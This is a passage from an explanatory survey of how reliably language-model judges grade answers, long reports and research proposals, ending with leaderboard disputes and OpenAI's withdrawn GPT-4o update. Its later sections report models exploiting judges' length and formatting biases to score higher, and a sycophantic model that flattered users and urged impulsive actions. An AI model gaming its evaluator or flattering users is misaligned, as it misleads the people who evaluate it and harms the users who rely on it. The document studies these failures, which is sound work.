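How well a judge matched people's preferences was a poor predictor of these results. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, while Minimax M2.7 ranked 17th on MT-Bench and fifth on JudgeBench. The MT-Bench scores were so close that small differences moved a judge several places, but that alone can't easily explain Llama's drop of 15 places.

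A score of 96% also depends on which model made the mistakes. The JudgeBench pairs contain mistakes that GPT-4o made in 2024, and current models are much stronger. When Tan and colleagues built a second set of pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses, that model's accuracy as a judge was 44.8%, down from 64.3% on the GPT-4o pairs. The method selects questions that the model writing the responses gets right only some of the time, so a model's own pairs are especially hard for it to judge. A 2026 judge might likewise miss far more mistakes in responses from a model as capable as itself, and those are the mistakes a developer needs it to find when testing a new model. The JudgeBench pairs have also been public since 2024, so some may have ended up in training data.

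### Judging questions the judge can't answer

Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, so a judge might be able to grade answers to questions it couldn't solve. Tan and colleagues tested this by having four models answer the JudgeBench questions. Overall, the models were about as good at solving as at judging. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions and judged 56.6% of the answer pairs correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% and judged 64.3% correctly.

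All four models judged mathematics better than they solved it, but judged code worse than they wrote it. GPT-4o scored 58.9% at solving the mathematics problems and 75.0% at judging the solutions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88.1% of the coding problems but picked the correct program in only 64.3% of the pairs. A faulty program may fail on a single unusual input, which is easy to miss when reading the code.

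A judge can have similar average accuracy at answering and grading without failing on the same questions in both roles. *No Free Labels* (2025) tested this more directly and found a strong connection between a model's ability to answer a question and its ability to grade responses to it. Judges that agreed well with human annotators overall still struggled to grade responses to questions they couldn't answer. For example, a judge that can answer 80% of the questions, and grades those with 95% accuracy but the rest with only 55%, is still 87% accurate overall. The hard questions, where it is nearly guessing, are also the ones most likely to separate strong models.

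Some of this connection could come from the questions themselves. On an easy question, the judge knows the answer and the response is usually right too, so even a judge that approves everything will tend to be correct. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) sets out a way to control for this. It records whether the judge answered a question correctly (*X*), whether it graded the response correctly (*Y*) and whether the response was correct (*Z*), then calculates the partial correlation:

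(*r*_XY − *r*_XZ × *r*_YZ) / √((1 − *r*_XZ²)(1 − *r*_YZ²))

Suppose *X* and *Y* correlate at 0.30, and *Z* correlates at 0.50 with *X* and 0.60 with *Y*. The partial correlation between *X* and *Y*, controlling for *Z*, is zero, so the judge's own ability would add nothing once the correctness of the response was taken into account.

A judge's gaps in knowledge can also distort a comparison between models. A judge that believes a wrong answer will approve any response that gives the same wrong answer, and reject responses that get the question right. In this invented example, the judge knows the answers to 80 of 100 questions:

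| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Right, and the judge agrees | 55 | 76 |
| Right, but the judge disagrees | 5 | 14 |
| Wrong in the same way as the judge | 10 | 4 |
| Wrong in another way | 30 | 6 |
| **True accuracy** | 60% | 90% |
| **Accuracy according to the judge** | 65% | 80% |

The judge still ranks the models correctly, but it halves the gap between them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found this pattern on questions from Stanford's HELM benchmark. Every judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own provider or family, and underrated more accurate ones. Shared mistakes can produce this result, which looks like self-preference, even if the judge has no preference for a familiar style.

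### What a reference answer adds

*No Free Labels* recommends giving the judge a correct answer written by a person as a reference. With a better reference, a weak judge such as Qwen 2.5 7B could agree with human annotators more closely than a stronger judge with a worse reference.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, measured the effect of giving the judge a reference, using 316 responses from the VerifyBench dataset. The judge reads a long piece of reasoning and decides whether its final answer is correct. They tested seven models, one of them both with and without extended thinking. Average accuracy was 54.9% without a reference and 81.7% with one.

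Weaker judges gained the most. GPT-4o-mini improved from 40.2% to 79.8% and GPT-5.2 from 70.9% to 82.3%, which narrowed the gap between them from 31 points to less than three. Adding a rubric to the reference lowered every judge's accuracy, to an average of 78.4%. A detailed list of criteria may distract judges when the task is essentially to compare two answers.

The reference had a built-in advantage because VerifyBench labels a response correct if it matches the reference. A judge given the reference only has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing, rather than work out the answer itself, but the judges still got this wrong 18% of the time. The responses came from cases on which strong models had disagreed, so average accuracy would probably be higher on ordinary cases, both with and without the reference. References helped much less in the benchmark's other tasks, which mostly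 lack a single final answer.

An expert has to write each reference answer, which reduces the savings from using a model judge. This is often affordable for a benchmark, because the same reference can be used to grade every model's answer to a question, but it makes less sense for a single user's one-off request.

### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A judge with a reference answer may approve a response because it resembles the reference, without checking the rest of the response. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) turned multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones and had DeepSeek-V4-Pro grade the responses against the official answers. Medical experts graded 743 of the responses, also using the official answers, and their agreement with the judge had a kappa of 0.649.

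The judge was more lenient than the experts, accepting 270 responses to their 220. Together with the kappa, these totals imply that it accepted about 83 responses that the experts had rejected, and rejected about 33 that they had accepted. A senior physician reviewed 74 of the disagreements. Some of these responses contained the expected answer but added something false, and others used medical terms that don't exist. The researchers conclude that model judges rely more on surface overlap with the reference and often miss errors elsewhere in the response.

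When such a response is entirely correct, matching the wording gives the right verdict, and an accuracy score can't show how the judge reached it. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, therefore scored judges on their stated reasons. They used the numbered documents that define internet standards, which newer documents sometimes replace. Each test question was about which document covered a topic on a given date. If the answer cited a document that had been replaced by that date, the judge got credit only for objecting on those grounds.

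The researchers also included the same answers with earlier dates, when the old document was still in force. In a pilot, one open model with 32 billion parameters objected to almost every citation of an old document, whatever the date, so it would have scored very well on a test made up only of outdated citations.

In the main experiment, four judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both the old document and the new one. In some conditions, all four also got a line from a record of replacements. When the record was correct, the judges caught all or nearly all of the 48 outdated citations, but so would a simple lookup in the record. The researchers then deleted half the replacements, so that the record listed 24 replaced documents as still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 outdated citations each judge caught:

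| Judge | Documents only | Documents and incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

The judges had the evidence in both conditions but mostly stopped using it once they could get an answer from the record. When the record was called an unverified note, or came with a warning that it might be incomplete, all the judges except Gemma again caught most of what they had missed with the record. These changes also brought back false alarms about documents that a newer one had updated but not replaced. Without a record, every updated document that the judges wrongly flagged had nearly the same title as the newer one, so even their good results may have depended partly on similar titles.

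Judges don't always defer to the information they are given. Shah and colleagues cite another study in which judges often ignored a wrong reference answer, and they suggest that the outcome depends on the task and the form of the information. A judge that ignores a wrong reference because it trusts its own belief may also ignore a correct one when that belief is wrong, which is when it most needs the reference.

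### Claims without an answer key

Most claims in an open-ended answer are unlike the questions in these tests. In a benchmark pair, one response is guaranteed to be right and the other wrong, so the judge can look for the error where they differ. In ordinary use, a judge may see only one response, or two that make the same mistake.

Questions with answer keys are also a selected group, because someone has already settled them. Textbooks and websites may discuss the answers, and developers can train models on similar problems. The training data may contain no settled answer to why a company failed or whether a treatment suits an unusual patient. A judge scoring claims like these is more likely to be working beyond its knowledge, and it has no reference answer to help it.

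Longer responses are harder to judge for correctness. In VerifyBench, judges check only whether the final answer is correct, but a report has no final answer that a judge could check instead of the whole. If a report contains 40 factual claims and a judge has a 95% chance of being right about each one, independently of the others, it will be right about all 40 only 13% of the time.

We therefore can't assume that a judge will be as accurate on such a report as it is on JudgeBench. To measure its error rate on the report, experts in the subject have to check a sample of the claims and compare their findings with the judge's verdicts. The experts will make mistakes too, particularly if they have little time.

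## Long reports scored by experts for depth

A long report can mention everything related to a question and barely answer it. Length and coverage (the number of topics a report touches on) are therefore easy to mistake for depth. Subject experts are best placed to see the difference, so several teams have compared model judges with experts on long reports.

Chen and colleagues, who ran the VerifyBench test of reference answers, describe a case in which a model judge greatly overrated a long response that lacked depth. A user wanted to simulate an external electric field around a single-atom catalyst in Gaussian, a chemistry program, without knowing which way the molecule would face. The hard part is choosing the direction of the field. The response ran to about 12,000 tokens and covered Gaussian's commands, a second program called VASP and other general material, but it gave only a few sentences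 to the direction. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87.

In another case, a user asked how Anthropic had implemented a new feature called Streamable HTTP, and the 14,000-token response mostly described a different kind of streaming. Qwen3-Max confused the two and gave the response 8.85, while the human score was 5.37. This error came from a gap in the judge's knowledge, and the length of the response may not have contributed to it.

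The researchers picked both cases as examples of failure. A three-point gap would matter less if Qwen3-Max overscored every report by the same amount, because its ranking would still be correct.

### Rankings on LongJudgeBench

The two cases come from LongJudgeBench, which Chen and colleagues released in 2026 to test how well judges rank or grade long outputs. It has 1,944 instances from six datasets. The outputs average about 9,250 tokens, compared with 194 for MT-Bench and 446 for JudgeBench. People with relevant training supplied the reference verdicts, but they often judged something other than depth. For the largest dataset, 640 research reports, they scored structure, presentation and bias. Three of the datasets come closer to depth:

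| Material | Human judges | What they judged | Average accuracy of model judges | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 research reports in Chinese | Three experts per report | Comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following, readability | 65% | 38–75% |
| 164 surveys of computer science topics | Two doctoral researchers per topic | Content: accuracy, coverage and depth | 54% | 17–78% |
| 90 pairs of medical reviews | Eight graduate students per pair | Insight: analytical depth and key findings | 50% | 39–60% |

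The averages and ranges cover eight model judges, each tested with and without a rubric and reference material. The best combination across the whole benchmark, Qwen3-Max with references, had an average accuracy of 0.674. That average drops to 0.643 when VerifyBench is excluded.

Chen and colleagues compare these results with a random baseline of 0.5, but guessing can score lower than that on most of the benchmark, so a judge that scores 50% may be doing better than chance. The judge scores each research report alone, and the researchers turn each pair of scores into a preference, which counts as correct only if it matches the experts' preference exactly, including ties. Experts' averaged scores rarely tie, but a model judge that tends to give round numbers often gives two reports the same score. If the experts never tie, a judge that ties on 20% of pairs and guesses on the rest will score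 40%. The researchers also count it as an error when a judge refuses a request or runs out of room for the text.

On the medical reviews, 0.5 is closer to the right baseline, because the judge compares two reviews directly, in both orders, and would score about 0.5 by always choosing the first. The average accuracy of 0.498 therefore looks much like guessing, on the dataset that tests depth most directly. But with only 90 pairs, any single judge's accuracy could be off by about ten percentage points.

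Rubrics raised accuracy on the Chinese reports from 55% to 71% but lowered it on the medical reviews from about 52% to 48%. Even with a rubric that lists insight as a criterion, a judge needs medical knowledge to recognise it in the reviews, which may explain the difference. The graduate students' idea of insight may also have been hard to put into a rubric.

The effect of text length on judges' accuracy varied by dataset. Chen and colleagues split each dataset into quarters by length and tested four of the stronger judges on each. Accuracy tended to fall with length in three datasets. On the Chinese reports it was highest in the second-shortest quarter, and on creative writing it didn't fall.

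Order bias was severe for some judges. Swapping the two texts led to inconsistent verdicts from GPT-5.2 on 46.0% of the creative writing pairs and 55.6% of the medical pairs. For Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, the rates were only 10.6% and 23.3%. But Kimi's accuracy on creative writing was only 56%, so most of its errors there were preferences that stayed the same in both orders and that the human evaluators didn't share.

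### Experts who disagree about reports

*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) measured how often experts agree with one another and with a model judge on ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of real computer science questions that call for long reports with citations. The team, from the Allen Institute for AI, hired five experts, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree. For each question, an expert spent 45 to 50 minutes reading three reports by different AI systems and awarding gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed.

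Two experts ranked every set, and they gave the same verdict on 55.0% of the pairs. Hwang and colleagues report that agreement rises to 82.9% with half credit when one expert called a tie and the other named a winner. But half credit could raise agreement to at most 77.5%, even if every disagreement were of this kind. Full credit would be consistent with the 82.9% figure. If full credit was used, the experts named opposite winners on about 17% of pairs, and most of their disagreements were about whether one report was better at all.

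The benchmark's judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scores four things and averages them:

- answer recall, the share of a list of necessary points that the report covers
- answer relevance, the share of paragraphs that address the question
- citation precision, the share of citations that support the claims they are attached to
- citation recall, the share of claims that their citations fully support

None of these measures depth, though answer relevance penalises padding like that in the Gaussian report. The average score matched an expert's preference on 51.6% of pairs, nearly as often as a second expert did. On pairs where both experts agreed, it matched their preference 62.4% of the time. Other judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, did about as well, at 51.5% to 57.1%.

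Rankings agreed more closely for whole systems than for individual reports. Hwang and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, ignoring ties. Tau was 0.40 for systems and 0.25 for reports. On the pairs where the experts agreed, it was 0.60 for systems and 0.36 for reports. Averaging many reports removes some of the noise, as it did on AlpacaEval's leaderboard. But six systems make only 15 pairs, so reversing one pair changes tau by 0.13.

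Much of the disagreement about systems concerned Elicit, a commercial research assistant that the judge ranked second and the experts fifth. Without it, tau for systems rises to 0.70. The researchers suspect that converting all the reports to one format made Elicit's harder to read. That is plausible, but excluding the system the judge and the experts disagree on most would raise agreement whatever the cause.

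Agreement also depends on how far apart the systems are in quality. When Hwang and colleagues kept only two systems of very different quality, the experts agreed with each other on 73.1% of pairs and the judge agreed with them on 83.7%. With the two best systems, which were close in quality, the figures were 55.3% and 43.4%. The judge would look excellent in the first test but poor in the second, which is the kind of comparison developers usually need help with.

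### How much the expert knows

An expert in computer science may know little about the specific question a report answers. In two further rounds, Hwang and colleagues matched questions to experts more carefully. In the "near-expert" round, four of them chose existing questions close to their own field. In the "deep-expert" round, all five wrote new questions about topics they knew very well, often from their own research.

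The judge's overall score matched near-experts' preferences on 65.0% of pairs (tau = 0.50) and deep experts' preferences on 57.3% (tau = 0.25). Hwang and colleagues conclude that a model judge can estimate how a general researcher would assess a report but can't yet reproduce the assessment of someone who knows the topic deeply.

The evidence for this is thin. The judge matched 39 of 60 verdicts from near-experts and 43 of 75 from deep experts, and the gap could easily be chance. The two rounds also used different questions and slightly different sets of experts and systems. On answer relevance the result was reversed, with the judge matching 43.3% of near-experts' verdicts and 54.7% of deep experts'. Still, the overall pattern is what one would expect if model judges know a field about as well as a competent outsider.

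The researchers then showed the experts 151 passages whose relevance the experts and the judge had disagreed on, along with the judge's reasoning where it was available. The experts could keep their own answer, switch to the judge's or call the matter subjective. They kept their own answer only 15% to 17% of the time. Near-experts switched more often, while deep experts more often called the difference subjective. The judge's answers may have reflected details that the experts had missed after an hour of reading. Its reasoning may also have persuaded some of them, since explanations make people more likely to accept a model's answer whether or not it is right.

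Experts also weigh qualities differently. One expert's preferences most closely followed their own ratings of relevance and coverage, while another gave much more weight to whether citations supported the claims, so a single overall score can't match both well.

### Comparing reports or scoring them one at a time

Scoring a report on its own is harder for a model than comparing it with another. In *DeepResearch RewardBench*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) assembled 160 pairs of reports, 138 sets of three and 33 sets of four. The reports in each set answer the same research question and differ in length by no more than 10%, so a judge can't do well just by picking the longest.

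Model judges were more accurate when they saw the reports together than when they scored each one separately. The average advantage was 24.8 percentage points for pairs, 26.0 for sets of three and 28.4 for sets of four. The separate scores clustered, most often at 80 and 85, so reports of different quality often received the same score.

Some of the advantage comes from how the benchmark treats those ties. A judge gets credit only if it scores the better report higher, so a tie counts as a mistake. Qwen3-235B's accuracy on pairs was 52.5% with single scores and 81.3% when it compared the reports. If its single scores had tied in 30% of pairs and favored the better report in 75% of the rest, its accuracy would be 52.5%, and breaking each tie with a coin toss would raise that to 67.5%. In this hypothetical case, about half of the gap between the two methods would come from the coarse scale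 and the rest from better judgment.

Ranking reports gets harder as their number grows. Qwen3-235B put four reports in exactly the right order 60.6% of the time, the best result, compared with 31.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 4% for random ordering. Shuffling the reports could also change a judge's accuracy by up to seven points.

The labels come partly from model judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored some of the reports against detailed criteria and a reference report, and o3-mini checked others against rubrics written by experts. PhD holders and students then removed the sets on which they completely disagreed with the models. The benchmark therefore measures how well a judge without a rubric matches the judgments of one with a rubric, on cases where people did not strongly object. Gemini 2.5 Flash has the highest average score of the 19 models, which may be partly because it is related to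 Gemini 2.5 Pro, the source of many of the labels.

The researchers examined 52 sets that at least two of three widely used judges got wrong. In 33 of them, the judge had assessed the reports on qualities outside the rubric. In only four did the judge mistake organisation, length or formatting for substance, although the 10% limit on length had already removed many chances to make that mistake. In another four, the judge overlooked missing or invented sources, often because it favoured precise numbers.

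One of the 33 shows how much scores can depend on the rubric. Two reports discussed whether small models learn reasoning better by imitating a larger model (distillation) or by reinforcement learning. The first covered the case for distillation, which the rubric weighted most heavily, and scored 0.556. The second covered evidence for reinforcement learning and scored 0.333. All three judges preferred the second report, but they had never seen the weights. An expert with different interests might also have preferred it.

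### Judging research proposals

A research proposal has no results to check, so judging it depends on knowing which ideas are important and likely to work. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this with proposals for AI safety research, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. For each question, four safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5 on their own, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

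Baig and colleagues estimate that researchers agreed on 53% of preferences before discussion. After discussion, they agreed on 68% of the preferences they held with strong confidence. Some disputes were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread a proposal. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs with an estimated human agreement of 77%.

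That estimate is indirect because often no single researcher in the opposing pair had scored both proposals. The team instead drew a score for each proposal from those researchers at random and compared the two. Where one other researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%, but this covers only 50 of the 92 pairs.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the labels on 60% of pairs, or about 55 of 92. The margin of error is roughly ten points, so Fable 5 is clearly behind the researchers but only just distinguishable from guessing. It scored 69% on 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. If those 74 are among the 92, it was right on only about four of the remaining 18, in which both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, in pairs like these 18, models give too much weight to how well each proposal answers the question.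 A proposal can answer the question closely and still be a bad idea, just as a report can cover every topic and still be shallow.

Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both are among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. The benchmark has too few pairs to show reliably which models judge proposals better. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models in *TASTE* had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

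These results look very different from those for *InsightPro*, in which Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.59 between GPT-6 Astra's scores for research ideas and the experts'. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of *r* means that a judge and an expert will put two random ideas in the same order with probability

1/2 + arcsin(*r*) / π

For 0.59, this is about 70%. The TASTE pairs should be easier than random ones, because the researchers saw a clear gap between the proposals. But one model wrote all the TASTE proposals with one method, while the *InsightPro* ideas came from six systems. As with the computer science reports, a judge may find it easier to tell good systems from bad ones than to tell a single system's good ideas from its bad ones.

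### Whether separate scores measure separate things

Many scoring forms ask a model for separate numbers for helpfulness, accuracy and depth. The numbers often rise and fall together, which proves little, because a careful writer may well produce reports that are both accurate and deep. A better test is whether each of the judge's scores matches the experts' score for the same quality more closely than their scores for other qualities. In this invented example, it hardly does:

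| | Experts' depth score | Experts' accuracy score |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge's depth score** | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| **Judge's accuracy score** | 0.57 | 0.61 |

Each correlation looks respectable, but the judge might as well have given one overall score.

The ScholarQA-CS2 study comes close to this test. The judge's answer recall score matched near-experts' overall preferences on only 25.0% of pairs, but matched their ratings of how fully the reports covered the answer on 58.3%. For deep experts, the figures were 25.3% and 60.0%. The score seems to capture coverage and not general quality. However, it has an advantage over a typical depth score because the judge works from a list of necessary points.

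A judge with a detailed rubric can also mark down a long answer for lack of depth. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4-mini, given a reference solution, to grade solutions to German law cases on ten qualities. One is "problem depth" (*Schwerpunktsetzung*, or emphasis on the issues that matter). Many solutions by the strongest models ran to more than 2,000 words and still received at most half marks for problem depth and for applying the law to the facts. Others, mostly from open-weight models, were well organised but argued from the wrong legal rules. Of about 1,800 solutions to published exam cases with at least one of these faults, only 119 had both, so the judge was not just marking down the same solutions on every quality.

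That doesn't show that the depth scores were right. Nagl and colleagues compared the judge with human graders on 45 solutions, each with three blind reviews. The judge's total scores correlated with the graders' average at 0.76, but at only 0.64 on solutions written by models. The judge and graders also agreed less about problem depth on these solutions, the kind the judge found long and shallow. The graders' own highest and lowest totals for a solution differed by an average of 23.9 points out of 100.

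Human scores for separate qualities can reflect one general impression, the halo effect described earlier. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tests whether model judges are more prone to this effect when scoring essays. It estimates how strongly a rater's separate scores stay linked after allowing for real differences between the essays, with 0 meaning no link. On one set of essays, the median for the model judges was 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for two trained people. On another set, the model median was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59 for the human raters.

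The model judges look better here, but the estimates depend heavily on the statistical model. The same human raters' values ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 when the analysis included only people, and from 0.36 to 0.59 when it also included the model judges. The study therefore treats the question as unresolved. It finds no credible evidence that model judges show more halo than trained people, which is a much weaker claim than saying that the model judges' scores are distinct.

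Model judges also score some qualities more consistently than others. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) estimates how much of the variation in a judge's scores reflects real differences between responses rather than noise. On HelpSteer-2, a set of rated chatbot responses, that share was 0.66 to 0.89 for helpfulness and complexity but 0.40 to 0.68 for coherence. This difference suggests that the judges were not repeating one overall impression under every heading. On another dataset, more detailed prompts made the scores more consistent.

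Having the judge score each quality in a separate request is one precaution against the halo effect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses this as its main method, citing research on the halo effect in people and related effects in models. A judge that never sees its accuracy score can't copy it when scoring depth. But it still reads the same report each time, so polished prose or a long list of topics can raise every score.

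## What happened on leaderboards and in training

In most of the studies so far, nobody had written the responses with the judge in mind. Developers do think about the judge when a public leaderboard ranks their models, because a high rank brings attention and money. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, writes that people now assess billions of dollars of investment by one leaderboard's scores. The pressure is more direct in training, where an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model to raise the score the judge gives it. In both settings, a model can score higher by exploiting the judge's weaknesses without giving better answers.

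### From votes to a ranking

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, ranks models by visitors' votes. The site reveals the models' names after each vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names are revealed count towards the ranking.

The Arena scores models with the Bradley-Terry method, because a plain win rate would favor models that met weak opponents. The method gives each model a strength and calculates its chance of beating another from the gap between their strengths. The reward model of Ouyang and colleagues uses the same formula. The site picks the strengths that best fit all the votes. If A beats B two times in three, and B beats C two times in three, the formula predicts that A will beat C four times in five, even if they have never met. The published scores are rescaled strengths, and a model with a 100-point lead over another is expected to win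 about 64% of votes between them.

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, extended the formula to estimate how much of a score comes from style. With length alone, it becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β_A − β_B + γz)))

where *z* is the difference in length divided by the combined length of the two answers. For answers of 520 and 500 tokens, *z* is 0.02. For answers of 40 and 20 tokens it is 0.33, although the difference is 20 tokens both times. The full version has similar terms for headings, bold type and lists. The regression can estimate γ separately from the strengths because each model sometimes writes the longer answer and sometimes the shorter one.

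Removing the estimated effect of style changed the ranking noticeably. Two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length had the largest effect, well ahead of formatting, whereas Soumik's model judges reacted most strongly to formatting.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't fully separate style from quality, since step-by-step reasoning, for example, makes an answer longer and often better. The effect of style also depends on the task. In August 2025, Arena stopped correcting its search leaderboard for style by default because style affected votes differently there, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

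In May 2026 the Arena began counting votes from comparisons it had inserted into ordinary one-to-one chats. In these votes, visitors favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. The Arena added a term to its regression to correct for each effect. The preference for the left is clearly a bias, but a model may be better at continuing a conversation that a related model began, in which case the second correction removes an advantage it deserved.

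### AlpacaEval's length correction

AlpacaEval's GPT-4 judge, which compares each model with a fixed baseline on 805 instructions, had a similar problem with length. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what a model's win rate would be if its responses were as long as the baseline's. They fitted this regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(judge prefers the model) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ + φ × tanh(*d*) + ψ*h*)))

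Here θ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, and *d* is the difference in length, measured in standard deviations. The tanh function flattens large differences, so a response three standard deviations longer gets only about 30% more credit for length than a response one standard deviation longer. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects this particular model's chances, whereas the Arena uses one length coefficient for all models. In the last term, *h* is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and ψ measures how strongly that difficulty affects this model's chances. To get the corrected win rate, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all 805 instructions.

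They tested the correction by asking models to answer either as concisely or in as much detail as possible:

| Model | Original win rate, concise to detailed | Corrected win rate, concise to detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9% to 64.3% | 41.9% to 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% to 24.6% | 23.0% to 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% to 24.4% | 18.2% to 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% to 12.8% | 15.8% to 22.0% |

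The correction worked well for GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral. But Claude 2.1's range shrank only from 15 points to 12, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's grew slightly, though it shrank relative to the model's win rate. Some of the remaining gap may reflect real differences in quality, because a detailed answer can be better than a concise one. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that changing the requested length could still move a model's corrected win rate between 23% and 29%.

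On the March 2024 AlpacaEval leaderboard, correcting for length moved the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote short answers, up 20 places. Several open models trained on preferences fell eight places. Dubois and colleagues see this as consistent with open models having exploited the judge's length bias. Ordinary preference training could also have made the models wordy, even if their developers weren't trying to score well on AlpacaEval.

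The correction raised AlpacaEval's correlation with the Arena's ranking from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the rise could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07). The Arena had not yet introduced style control, so if the improvement is real, it suggests that AlpacaEval's judge favoured long answers even more than the Arena's visitors did.

### The Llama 4 dispute

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick. Its launch announcement, which Willison quotes, reported an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". The downloadable version was different. LMArena said, in a statement Willison also reproduces, that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference."

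LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version of Maverick consistently wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. The public version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it, according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

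Meta replied that it experiments with many versions and had tuned this one for chat. Despite its headline, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the Arena did not specifically forbid custom versions and that Meta had labelled this one experimental. But the public couldn't download the version whose score Meta advertised. The gap between the two versions suggests that a developer can gain a lot by tuning a model for voters. It doesn't show how much of the gap came from style, since the experimental version may also have been better at conversation.

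### *The Leaderboard Illusion* and the reply

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that the Arena's problems went well beyond one model. It found that Meta had tested 27 unnamed model versions on the site in the run-up to Llama 4. Developers could test several versions and publish only the score of the one they released, which can inflate its ranking because the highest of several noisy measurements is usually too high.

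To demonstrate this, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The researchers also simulated the advantage of testing many versions, but the paper reports the results inconsistently. One summary gives an advantage of about 100 points for 10 versions, while the main text gives about 50 points for 20 versions.

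Arena replied that the first two scores had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer who could choose between them would still have published the higher one. Arena estimated that testing 50 versions would raise the score by about 11 points with 3,000 votes, and that this gain would shrink towards zero as new votes arrived. It also said any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for.

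Most of the gap between 50 points and 11 comes from different assumptions about how much the versions vary. If their scores follow a bell curve, the best of 20 is on average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 50 about 2.2. A gain of 50 points from 20 versions therefore implies a standard deviation of about 27 points, while the Arena's figure of 11 implies about 5. Luck alone would produce a standard deviation of roughly 5 points with 3,000 votes, so the Arena's estimate is consistent with the versions being equally good. If the versions really differ, the developer gains more, but mostly by finding a version that voters prefer.

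The Arena is therefore probably right that luck adds little to a score in the long run. But choosing among 27 versions by votes favors whatever voters like, including length and flattery, and new votes from similar visitors won't correct that.

Singh and colleagues also argue that access to Arena data helps developers train for the leaderboard. When they increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0 to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. The Arena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions scored by a model judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen with human voters.

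Another disagreement, over open models' share of the Arena's data, is mostly about definitions. The Arena disputed a figure of 8.8% and gave its own of 40.9%. The paper's 8.9% covers only fully open-source models. Adding the paper's 29.7% for other models with downloadable weights gives 38.6%, close to the Arena's number.

Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models, and the Arena earns money by selling evaluations to developers. The Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets developers test several versions of a model and withdraw them. If a developer tests a model anonymously and then releases it, the Arena marks the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Developers who offer a model early through the site must confirm that the public release will be identical.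 The Arena has not adopted the researchers' proposal to publish every score, including those of unreleased versions.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before the launch.

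The update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. OpenAI released the update on the basis of the test scores and the user trial, and later called this the wrong decision.

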